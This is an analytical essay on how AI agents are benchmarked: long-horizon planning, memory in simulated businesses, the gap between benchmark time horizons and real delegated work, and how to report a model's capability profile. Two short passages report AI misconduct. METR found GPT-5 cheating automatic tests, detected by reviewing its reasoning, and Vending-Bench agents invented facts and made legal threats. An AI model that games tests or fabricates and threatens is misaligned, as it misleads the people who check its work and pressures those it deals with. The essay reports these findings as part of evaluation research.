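SokoBench's straight corridors offer no tempting wrong turns, so a model can't fail by choosing a short-term gain. Monti and colleagues think the models failed mainly because they miscounted the squares, with a small chance of error at each one. The results are thus better evidence for the build-up of small errors than for short-sighted planning. Monti and colleagues also describe the test as a sanity check whose results may not carry over to richer planning problems.

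### Whole plans and next steps

In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of planning on more realistic requests. In one, the model writes a complete plan before acting, including which tools to use and in what order. In the other, it sees what has happened so far and chooses the next one to three actions. Another language model judges whether the plan would work.

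| Model | Whole plan correct | Next steps correct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 69.2% | 14.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 2.9 |

All 12 models did better at next steps than at long-horizon planning. The two columns use different sets of questions, but Sun and colleagues also found a consistent gap when they used the same 300 underlying cases for both.

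A whole plan contains more decisions than a single next step, so some gap would appear even if models planned well and only slipped occasionally. If a whole plan amounted to three independent next-step decisions, GPT-4o's 57.6% would become 19%, almost exactly its actual whole-plan score. GPT-5's 77.4% would become 46%, far below the 74.5% it achieved, so GPT-5 must have been doing something better than making separate guesses. The gap was largest for the older and weaker models, so it looks more like a weakness that training can reduce than a permanent limit.

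GPT-5's whole plans were still easily disrupted. Adding between two and ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones lowered its score on a subset of whole-plan cases from 77.3% to 55.4%. Its next-step score fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%. Choosing one wrong tool early in a plan can make all the later steps fail, while a model that chooses one step at a time can adjust to what each tool returns.

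Revising a plan also helped. For 200 customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench, GPT-4o wrote a plan, received one round of criticism from Gemini 3 Pro and revised it. The share of correct plans rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, but the average reward from carrying them out rose much less, from 0.56 to 0.63 out of 1. Bad planning can therefore explain only part of GPT-4o's failures on these tasks.

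### Memory and a simulated start-up

In a simulated business, an agent also has to remember what it has learned. YC-Bench, the one-year start-up simulation by He and colleagues, gives the agent $200,000, eight employees and a market of contracts from six clients. Success with a client builds trust, which can halve the work in that client's later contracts. Every completed contract also raises the pay of the staff who worked on it, so the agent has to find better-paying work as the year goes on.

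About a third of the clients are traps. They offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts a contract, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. A missed deadline costs 35% of the fee. These clients aren't labeled as unreliable, so the agent has to notice the pattern in its own failures.

The agent sees only the last 20 turns of its history, out of hundreds. To keep anything longer, it must write it on a scratchpad, which the scaffold shows it at every turn. He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each in early 2026, including these six:

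| Model | Average final funds | Bankruptcies in three runs | Scratchpad entries per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 | 0.4 |

Only five of the 12 models made a profit on average, and only the top three did so consistently. Use of the scratchpad was the strongest predictor of success, according to He and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and had usually identified the bad clients by about turn 25. In two-thirds of runs across all models, the model never mentioned blacklisting a client. The researchers attribute 47% of bankruptcies to models failing to spot the bad clients.

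The link between notes and success is only a correlation across 12 models, and a model that takes good notes probably does other things well too. Gemini 3 Flash made a profit with about two entries per run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote nearly as often as Opus and still went bankrupt twice. At turn 7 of one run, Sonnet wrote down a correct formula for whether a contract was feasible and a rule to take one contract at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. Forgetting can't explain the mistake, because the note was still visible to it.

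Grok 4.20 behaved similarly. It noted that it had one month of money left, then took a contract from a client it had never succeeded with. Many other failures came from assigning the wrong employees to a job or spreading them over too many jobs. The agent could look up the amount of work and each employee's speed before deciding, so these failures didn't involve hidden information or long memory. The agent either didn't do the calculation or didn't apply it.

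He et al. also varied how much history four of the models could see. When the history grew from 20 turns to 30, GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds more than doubled and Gemini 3 Flash's rose by 27%, but GPT-5.4's fell. All four models did worse once the history passed a certain length, so giving an agent more history doesn't reliably help.

A better-designed memory can still make a very large difference. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped when its scaffold preserved more than the model's own notes. The model and the games stayed the same, so this is much stronger evidence that memory affects performance than the correlation in YC-Bench.

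Vending-Bench, the vending-machine simulation that inspired YC-Bench, found more dramatic failures in early 2025. According to He and colleagues, all the models tested fell into loops of failure and rarely recovered. Some invented facts or made legal threats. Vending-Bench gives quicker feedback than YC-Bench, because a badly chosen price shows up in the next day's sales. Slow feedback therefore can't be the whole reason those agents failed, although an agent that has lost track of its situation may not use quick feedback sensibly either.

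### *The Illusion of Thinking* and the limits of a test

In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which started a wide argument about whether failures on long puzzles show an inability to reason. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved the short versions but failed completely beyond a certain length. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although those seemed to need more.

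Critics replied that the test itself could produce this collapse. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. A model that has to write out every move may run out of space before it finishes, even if it has the right method. Others objected that the models had no tools. A program of a few lines can solve the puzzle, so an agent that can run code doesn't need to write out thousands of moves itself. In a published comment, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan called the apparent limit on reasoning an "agentic gap".

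Another interpretation, from Sinha and colleagues, is that the models had a plan but failed to carry it out, since they followed the correct procedure for many moves before going wrong. If a model gets 99.9% of moves right and never repairs a mistake, it will solve the 10-disc puzzle about 36% of the time and the 15-disc puzzle practically never. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't require a sudden loss of reasoning ability. But neither small errors nor a shortage of space readily explains why the models wrote less on harder puzzles. Monti and colleagues looked for the same drop in SokoBench, but their models wrote more as the corridors got longer.

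SokoBench also shows that output limits and missing tools can't explain every failure. The models it tested could write up to 32,768 tokens and often reached that limit on long corridors, even though a solution needs no more than about 100 moves. They ran out of space mainly because they kept repeating the same moves or thoughts. GPT-5-mini improved only modestly when it could use a program that solves such puzzles perfectly. The model usually described the puzzle in a valid format but often got the corridor's length wrong, so the program solved the wrong puzzle.

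### Very long work with reliable checks

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. A computer checked the proof. Success on that scale would be almost impossible if agents' errors accumulated uncorrected.

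An agent can complete much longer tasks when its steps are checked reliably. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a checker catches 90% of the errors, never rejects a correct step, and lets the agent try again. Only about one accepted step in 1,000 would be wrong, so the agent would have a 50% chance of finishing about 690 steps without an error, compared with 69 steps without the checker. A proof checker catches practically every invalid step, so a proof can be extremely long.

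The 88 hours is running time, not a time horizon. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of running time, but without having to make a century of dependent decisions in sequence. Agents can explore many routes at once and drop the ones that fail, and a bad choice by one needn't harm the others, whereas a company that has lost its best customer can't go back and try another route.

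The origin of the method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If people supplied the approach, the agents did less of the high-level planning, though they still did a huge amount of difficult work. Either way, the result is excellent evidence that agents can complete very long tasks when they can check their work, and weaker evidence about how well they plan when the consequences of their decisions appear late.

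METR's November 2026 results, as Newsroom America reports them, show a similar split between work that a program can check and work that needs judgment. When METR asked AI systems to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. This task tests more than planning, since a designer also needs to know what is worth measuring.

### Which planning results still apply

Several of the best-known failures come from models that developers have since replaced. The rapid breakdown on running totals affected models that answered without reasoning, and it had largely disappeared in GPT-5 by September 2025. The strongest models in SokoBench date from August 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since completed ARC-AGI-3 games that run to hundreds of moves, so a general limit of 25 moves is no longer believable. Those games show the result of each move, however, whereas SokoBench requires the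 whole solution in advance. A model could improve greatly at acting on feedback without improving as much at planning a full solution.

For GPT-5, the gap between scores on whole plans and next steps had already shrunk to about three points, although its trouble with irrelevant tools may have lasted longer. Even on the more recent YC-Bench, three models had made large, consistent profits by April 2026, so the benchmark doesn't prove that AI agents can't manage a simulated company for a year. It is more useful for showing that the weaker models tended to write a sensible rule and then break it, which a test of planning alone would have missed.

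The best evidence of a remaining weakness comes from SMB Bench, where GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of late 2026, finishes about $3,000 a quarter behind the program that follows experienced buyers' practice. The scaffold provides ample tools and space, so a lack of either probably doesn't explain the gap. The model may be misjudging how customers will react weeks later, or losing track of what it has already learned about them. Testing the same model with a fuller memory, and separately with a simulator of customers' reactions, would help to distinguish these explanations.

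## Whether test results carry over to real work

The wholesaler in SMB Bench and its customers are simulated, so some critics of AI testing would give little weight to GPT-6 Astra's results there, good or bad. They hold that a system shows it can do a job only by doing it for someone who needs it done, to that person's standard.

The author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) comes close to this position in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmark makers need tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure, which favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones found in real work, even within computer science. He doesn't blame forecasters for relying on such tests when they had nothing better. But AI companies have begun to publish data on what their systems do in daily use, and Naam thinks it is time to "shift from being AI theorists to being AI empiricists".

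Witkin notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work, forecasts based on them are also unreliable.

Judging AI by completed work doesn't always lead to low estimates of its capability. The Navier–Stokes solution counts, because it was finished work on a problem that mathematicians wanted solved. But on this view, success at mathematics doesn't show that AI can succeed at running a wholesaler.

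It is also hard to measure AI capability using real work. Jobs differ from month to month, and usually nobody knows how a person would have done on the same one. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance* (Schoon, 2026) covered claims that Google's new model "struggles" in real-world use, one day after Google launched it with impressive scores. Google stood by the model. Early complaints like these are weak evidence, because people whose work went smoothly have little reason to report it.

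### What OpenAI's agents finished

Companies can get better evidence than anecdotes by recording which tasks their staff delegate to agents and how those tasks turn out. OpenAI published such figures for its own researchers in November 2026. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) presents this as a sign that AI development could speed up.

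Results varied widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs a trained model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second result as a 75% failure rate on complex coding tasks. The 46% figure would badly mislead a manager whose team writes that kind of software.

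Nobody picked these tasks for being easy to mark, which is their great advantage over a benchmark, but somebody or something still has to decide which attempts succeeded. OpenAI used an AI classifier for its September report on the same kind of work, and The Rundown AI points out that the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. Suppose 100 tasks produce 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 results the classifier can't judge. Leaving out the 20 gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Uncertain results are probably most common in open-ended work, which critics say benchmarks neglect.

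The rise from 23% to 46% may also partly reflect a change in the tasks. The Rundown AI says that troubleshooting and monitoring research runs had grown as a share of agents' work by September, and agents succeed most often at monitoring. If success rates had stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code, moving a tenth of all tasks from serving code to monitoring would have raised the average by 5.4 points. This kind of shift could explain the whole rise only if researchers had moved about 43% of their tasks in seven months, which seems too much. The agents therefore almost certainly improved, though perhaps by less than the two figures suggest.

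Researchers' choices about which tasks to delegate can also hide improvement. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and a researcher gives it four routine tasks for every hard one. Its overall success rate is 60%. Its successor succeeds at 85% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones, so the researcher trusts it more and makes 70% of the delegated tasks hard ones. The better agent's overall success rate is then only 53.5%. The improvement would show only on a fixed set of tasks, which is what a benchmark provides.

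OpenAI's researchers also used an unusually large amount of AI. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and according to Udinmwen the heaviest users reached $23,000. Few other employers would pay that much, so the same agents may complete less work elsewhere.

Agents can also finish tasks without advancing research. OpenAI counts experiments and changed lines of code among its outputs, but an experiment can be pointless and a change can make a program worse. The Rundown AI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the supply of computing power had also grown, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. Researchers at Google also use agents, and the company's safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. It does find that some parts of the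 work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

### Naam's ratio of 33 to 1

Naam used OpenAI's figures, and similar ones from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, to estimate how far benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. He used a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, to estimate the time horizon METR would measure at 80% success. That estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon at the same success rate and 41 times Google's.

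He makes two further comparisons. One uses *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that foresees extremely rapid progress. The other uses an estimate for the best models of 1 September 2026, whose 80% horizon he puts at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. Multiplying those by his other ratios gives the remaining lengths in this table:

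| 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Benchmark estimate for matching models | 6.6 hours (33 times) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 22 hours (111 times) | 17 hours (114 times) |
| Benchmark estimate for the best models | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |

An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is consistent with agents completing nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. If an S-shaped curve like METR's passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at 170 minutes, roughly the middle of the two-to-four-hour range on a logarithmic scale, it crosses 50% at about 130 minutes. The 80% horizon is then about 9% of the 50% horizon, the same proportion METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5.

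Choosing 80% therefore makes the gap look larger. METR's latest results put recent models at about a work week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is about 19 times the 130 minutes on OpenAI's curve. The difference is still very large, but Naam's 33 partly reflects how often agents fail at short jobs.

### Objections to the ratio

In an addendum, Naam responds to three criticisms: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks may be impossible.

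Each extra ECI point multiplies the estimated horizon, so a small error in a model's score can change the result by hours. Naam's *AI 2027* comparison avoids the ECI but relies on a forecast instead of a measurement. METR's own results are a better check. For the models discussed earlier, METR's 80% horizons were mostly between a tenth and a fifth of their 50% horizons, so a work week at 50% implies about four to eight hours at 80%. Naam's 6.6 hours falls inside that range, but his 26.7 hours would require a 50% horizon of at least 130 hours, far more than a work week. METR's results are therefore reasonably consistent with the ratio of 33 but not with the ratio of 133.

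Anthropic's position matters mainly to that larger ratio, because the smaller ones compare each company's data with an estimate for matching models. Naam says Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR found that Anthropic's models are accelerating the company's progress, but Anthropic made METR redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence. He is right that outsiders can't check how well Anthropic's agents do on delegated work, but this also means they can't rule out that those agents do much better than OpenAI's.

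The third criticism can be tested with arithmetic. Benchmark makers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. Suppose a tenth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible at every length. The agents' success rate on the possible ones would be 89% at 12 minutes and 51% in the two-to-four-hour range. Fitting the same kind of curve would put their 80% horizon at about 30 minutes and reduce the ratio from 33 to about 13.

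Even if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the agents would have completed only about 58% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks. Their 80% horizon would still be under two hours, compared with 6.6 hours on the benchmarks. Impossible requests could explain the rest of the difference only if they were much more common among long tasks. They may well be in research, because a longer project has more chances to depend on a false assumption.

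A different correction could be larger, because much of the gap may come from METR and OpenAI counting the hours of different kinds of workers. On a few issues in code they knew, METR's staff were 5 to 18 times faster than outside engineers like those who supply most of its human times. OpenAI's estimates may instead describe researchers who know their own systems. If so, a task that METR would rate at one hour might count as 3 to 12 minutes at OpenAI, and this alone would reduce the ratio from 33 to between 2 and 7. The staff comparison was too small to establish the size of the correction, and some of METR's tasks need little background knowledge.

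Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Results on longer tasks suggest otherwise, since an increase from 23% to 46% nearly triples the odds of success. On the curve fitted above, that corresponds to about 2.6 doublings of task length in seven months, or one every 2.7 months. A steeper curve, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, gives a doubling about every four months. METR's trend of one doubling every 3.6 months lies between the two, although a shift towards easier tasks would make the real pace slower.

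Both findings can be true at once. If agents fail short tasks because a request was unclear or a file was missing, a stronger model may do little to raise the 80% horizon. It can still do much better on long tasks. A claim that real-world progress is slow is therefore incomplete without the success rate it refers to.

### Tasks that only experts can mark

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research. A program can't mark these tasks, so experts have to rate the results. In the evaluation-design task, METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and, as Newsroom America reports, fell short of human performance.

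The two tasks test different halves of research, coming up with something worthwhile and recognising it. An agent that rarely had a good idea could still find a good design by producing a thousand and keeping the best, if it could reliably recognise a good one. The Navier–Stokes agents relied on a proof checker for the second half. Nothing similar exists for evaluation design, so a model that is poor at both halves can't compensate by making more attempts.

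The finding of zero useful designs is hard to interpret without knowing how many designs by people would satisfy the same judges. METR specialises in evaluation, so it may already have considered and rejected ideas that would help a newcomer. A fair comparison would mix in proposals from human applicants and hide from the judges who wrote each one. In the philosophy task, arguments have no answer key, so a score for judging them probably has to measure agreement with some group of people, and people may agree with other people more easily than a model does.

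Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who had questioned GPT-4's exam results in 2023, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models did poorly on them. He said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. One likely cause of the poor results is how models are trained. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. This explanation is plausible, but the two tasks don't test it, because they also differ from coding in subject, in how much similar text the models were trained on, and in how strict the judges are.

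### The same code under two standards

METR had run a cleaner comparison in August 2025 by scoring the same work in two ways. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken experienced developers an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers on 38% of the tasks. People then reviewed the code as a maintainer would, to decide whether the project could accept it, and found none of it ready to use as it stood.

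The agent passed about as often as its time horizon would predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, so it should pass slightly longer tasks a little under half the time. METR's test results therefore carried over quite well to real projects when automatic tests also scored the work there. They carried over less well when people applied the projects' full standards, because much of the code worked but had too few tests, poor documentation or formatting that broke the project's rules.

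Code that fails review can still save time. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair an attempt that had passed the tests, a third of the 1.3 hours that the original work took. Maintainers who count only code they can accept unchanged would rate the agent at zero, but it might still be useful to a project with a developer available to fix its code. The developer would also have to read the failed attempts, which reduces the time saved.

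With only 18 tasks, an agent whose true acceptance rate was 15% would still have about a 5% chance of getting none accepted. Human contributors often revise their code after review, so a fairer test would give the agent the reviewers' comments and let it try again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also far weaker than the models of late 2026, and it seems a newer model could get documentation and formatting right if told the rules. The experiment is better evidence that automatic tests can miss most of what a reviewer cares about than of how much today's models' scores would drop under human review.

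Automatic scoring can also be wrong because an agent has tricked the tests. Before GPT-5's release, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning, and the review detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The figure of 26 minutes to tidy a nearly finished job doesn't apply to code that passes this way.

### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released the Remote Labor Index, which extended human review to whole projects. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer about 11 hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether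 a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

The best agent at launch, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. GPT-5 passed on 1.7%. Many submissions were incomplete, contained damaged files or fell below a professional standard. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) still described AI as failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026 came out after that, so the figure does not measure what they can do.

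Length explains only part of these low scores. METR's curve, with GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and a slope of 0.6, would give the model about a 20% chance of completing an 11-hour task, more than ten times its actual success rate on these projects. This estimate is rough because it treats every project as if it had the median length. But the remaining gap is large, and the projects differ from METR's tasks in several ways at once. Many require the agent to look at a drawing or a video and notice what is wrong, and poor vision was already a known weakness. The evaluators also demand professional quality, whereas METR's programs check only whether the result meets certain conditions.

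The Index marks each project as a pass or a fail, so agents can improve a great deal before their scores rise. An agent whose animations go from unusable to nearly acceptable still gets zero for them. The Index therefore also ranks agents by comparing their submissions with each other, and this ranking shows steady improvement among agents that nearly always fail. The score could then rise quickly once many projects approach the passing standard together. However, the MIT article introduces research that challenges the idea that models surge from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years.

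The Remote Labor Index is a compromise for readers who want evidence from completed work. Its projects and prices were real, but no client is waiting for the agent's version, and the agent can't ask what the client meant. Every agent gets the same 240 projects, so a change in the score can't come from a change in what people chose to delegate. OpenAI's internal data come from work that people actually delegated, but changes in what they delegate can affect the results.

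### Which differences have been measured

Differences in quality standards are the best-supported reason that test results may not carry over to real work. METR scored the same code in two ways, so harder tasks or a weaker agent can't explain why the success rate fell from 38% to zero. METR measured this drop with one old model on two projects, so its exact size may not apply elsewhere.

Researchers have measured how missing context affects people, as in METR's comparison of its staff with outside engineers, but they have done much less to measure how it affects agents. Missing context may hurt agents less than people, since an agent can read a whole code base in minutes, and agents may also gain less from being told what the staff know. Giving an agent the same tasks with and without notes from an experienced employee would be a fairly easy way to settle this.

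Some evidence suggests that models do better on tasks whose results a program can check. They do worse on METR's judgment tasks than on coding, and they did worse on the messier half of its original tasks. But in both comparisons the tasks also differ in other ways, so the claim that models lag on work a program can't check because nobody can train them on it remains a conjecture.

There is even less evidence for other proposed differences. Nobody has published a count of how many delegated tasks are impossible, or a comparison of the tasks researchers give to agents with the ones they keep. A company that already logs its agents' work could easily collect the data for both. Assigning a few hundred tasks to agents at random, and having the people who wanted them done review the results, would tell us more about real work than another ratio between two time horizons measured in different ways.

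## One model under several measures, and how to report a profile

GPT-6 Astra has results on an unusually wide range of tests, so it is useful for comparing the impressions that different measures give. In the table below, the mathematics and science scores come from OpenAI's launch announcement, and *GPQA Diamond* (2026) gives the human expert score. The general score comes from Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Faisal reports the main time horizon, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives the time horizon for answers without written reasoning. The business, everyday-question and puzzle results come from the organisations and researchers behind those tests. The last column shows how a reader might label the model from that row alone.

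| Measure | Result | Human comparison | Conditions | Label from this row alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4, revised) | 97.6% | None given | Best reasoning setting | Research mathematician |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 96.0% | PhD-level experts: 69.7% | Best reasoning setting, multiple choice | Better than a PhD |
| General score (ECI) | 166 | None | Many benchmarks combined | No human equivalent |
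| Time horizon, probably at 50% success | About a work week | Skilled people new to the project, with mostly estimated times | METR's November 2026 tasks | Contractor for week-long jobs |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Not reported | – | – | None |
| 50% time horizon without written reasoning | Probably 15–40 minutes | Human times for other tasks | No written reasoning | Helper for half-hour jobs |
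| Simulated produce buying (SMB Bench) | $7,749 in 90 days | Not measured; a program based on experienced buyers earned $10,795 | Tools and a notebook | Trainee buyer |
| Questions people find easy (Humanity's First Exam) | 96.8% on one try, 83.4% on all 16 tries | Four people: 90.8% on one try | No tools | Ordinary adult who sometimes slips |
| Unfamiliar puzzle games (ARC-AGI-3) | 62.7% or 99.9% | Median player among about 500 members of the public | Own notes only, or saved reasoning too | Slow learner, or quicker than most people |
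| Judgment (designing AI evaluations) | Not reported for Astra | Not reported | METR staff judge the designs | None |

### Research mathematics at 97.6%

Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath. According to the software company MindStudio, a mathematics professor said he could barely solve some of the problems himself and hoped that AI systems would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, scored close to zero.

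Astra's 97.6% appears to mean that it solved 40 of 41 problems, since a total of 41 also fits the scores OpenAI lists for three Claude models, two at 87.8% (36 problems) and one at 73.2% (30). If the 41 problems are a random sample of problems this hard, the 95% confidence interval for Astra runs from about 87% to nearly 100%.

Epoch AI has disclosed that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as another software company, Vellum, notes. That access could give OpenAI's models an advantage on the test, but it can't explain Astra's new results. For more than a decade, the best proof showed that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186.

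"Research mathematician" is therefore a fair label for Astra's ability to solve hard problems that somebody has already stated. FrontierMath doesn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on.

### How the label changes

Astra was worse at ordering vegetables than its mathematics score alone might suggest. In the simulation, it closed only 31% of the earnings gap between the fixed buying rule and the program based on experienced buyers. People can be uneven in this way too, and many mathematicians would make poor produce buyers. But an employer would expect a clever person to learn the job over a season, whereas Astra can learn from last month only if it wrote down the right things or knows to look them up.

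The label can also change with the conditions. With written reasoning, Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, on a different set of tasks. A figure of half an hour could be reported as a serious weakness because it is much shorter than a week, or as startling progress because the study that introduced the second set of tasks had expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

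Two tests can also share a name. OpenAI reports a score of 41.4% for Astra on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports 69% on Artificial Analysis' own version of the test. A reader who compared one model's score on the original with another's on the adaptation could easily pick the wrong model.

OpenAI reports the highest score at any reasoning setting, so different scores in its announcement may come from different settings. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Astra costs $0.82 per task at the low setting and $3.26 at the maximum. A customer who pays for the low setting may get a noticeably weaker system than the one in the table.

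### What an average hides

OpenAI's announcement also gives a score of 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert-level questions, with tools. Averaging four of its results shows how much a single number can leave out:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
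| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| **Average** | **73.1%** | **69.5%** |

Astra's average of 73% is about 16 points from the closest of its four scores. A model that scored 73% on all four tests would have the same average but be much worse than Astra at mathematics and much better at business workflows. The average also puts Astra ahead of Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 does better on Humanity's Last Exam.

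A more careful general score has the same problem. Lee gives Astra 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two points ahead of Fable 5.1. Calculated from mathematics benchmarks alone, Astra's score is 170, a record. On software engineering it gets 164 and Fable 5.1 gets 167, so a software company that bought the model with the higher general score would get the one with the lower software score. (These gaps are small enough that the company should also compare prices and try both.)

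General scores can also change while the models stay the same. OpenAI's announcement uses version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Astra scored 61.2, Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9. By 9 September, within days of Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis was giving Astra and Fable 5.1 the same score, 53, and Astra's lead over Sol had grown from 0.3 points to 6. Since Fable 5.1's score fell by nearly 13 points, the index itself must have changed.

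### The same measures for GPT-5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. MindStudio gives its reported score on FrontierMath Tier 4 as 10–20%. METR's task lengths for it, quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Since then, OpenAI's models have almost closed the gap in research mathematics, and the length of task they can finish has grown more than tenfold, though METR has changed its tasks. Whether they have become better buyers or make fewer slips on easy questions is harder to tell, because SMB Bench and Humanity's First Exam came out only in 2026. Judgment has improved somewhat. Faisal writes that METR rated every model's evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Opus 5.5 is a different model from Astra, so its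 result can't fill the gap in Astra's row.

### Eight steps for reporting a profile

Whether a profile is useful depends on what someone plans to do with it. The steps below use the example of a produce wholesaler deciding which work to give Astra and how closely to check it.

1. State the decision that the estimate will serve. Otherwise people tend to quote whichever number is most impressive or most alarming. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code, on one attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure matters to someone worried about attackers, but the wholesaler needs orders to be right every morning, so it should look for results on repeated success.

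2. Choose the task families before seeing the results. This prevents people from picking the flattering ones, even by accident. The news site EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own collection of tasks from 44 occupations. On Artificial Analysis's adaptation of GDPval, Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means Sol's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons. OpenAI may have had other reasons for leaving GDPval out, but a list fixed in advance would have exposed the gap. The wholesaler's list might be ordering, stock records, delivery notes and customer emails.

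3. Include tasks that people find easy. A test made only of hard mathematics and science would miss the slips that Astra makes on Humanity's First Exam. The wholesaler should include things it would never think to test in a job applicant, such as counting the crates in a delivery photo.

4. Report two success rates, each with an interval. Astra's 96.8% on one try looks close to perfect, but 83.4% on all 16 tries shows that it has trouble with some part of about one family of questions in six. Prunty and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of 81,000 users in which reliability was the top concern, and the stricter rate is a better guide to it. An interval keeps readers from taking a figure too literally. With 136 families of questions, the 83.4% has a margin of about 6 points either way. Long time horizons, such as the one Cotra discusses for Claude Opus 4.6, can be far less certain.

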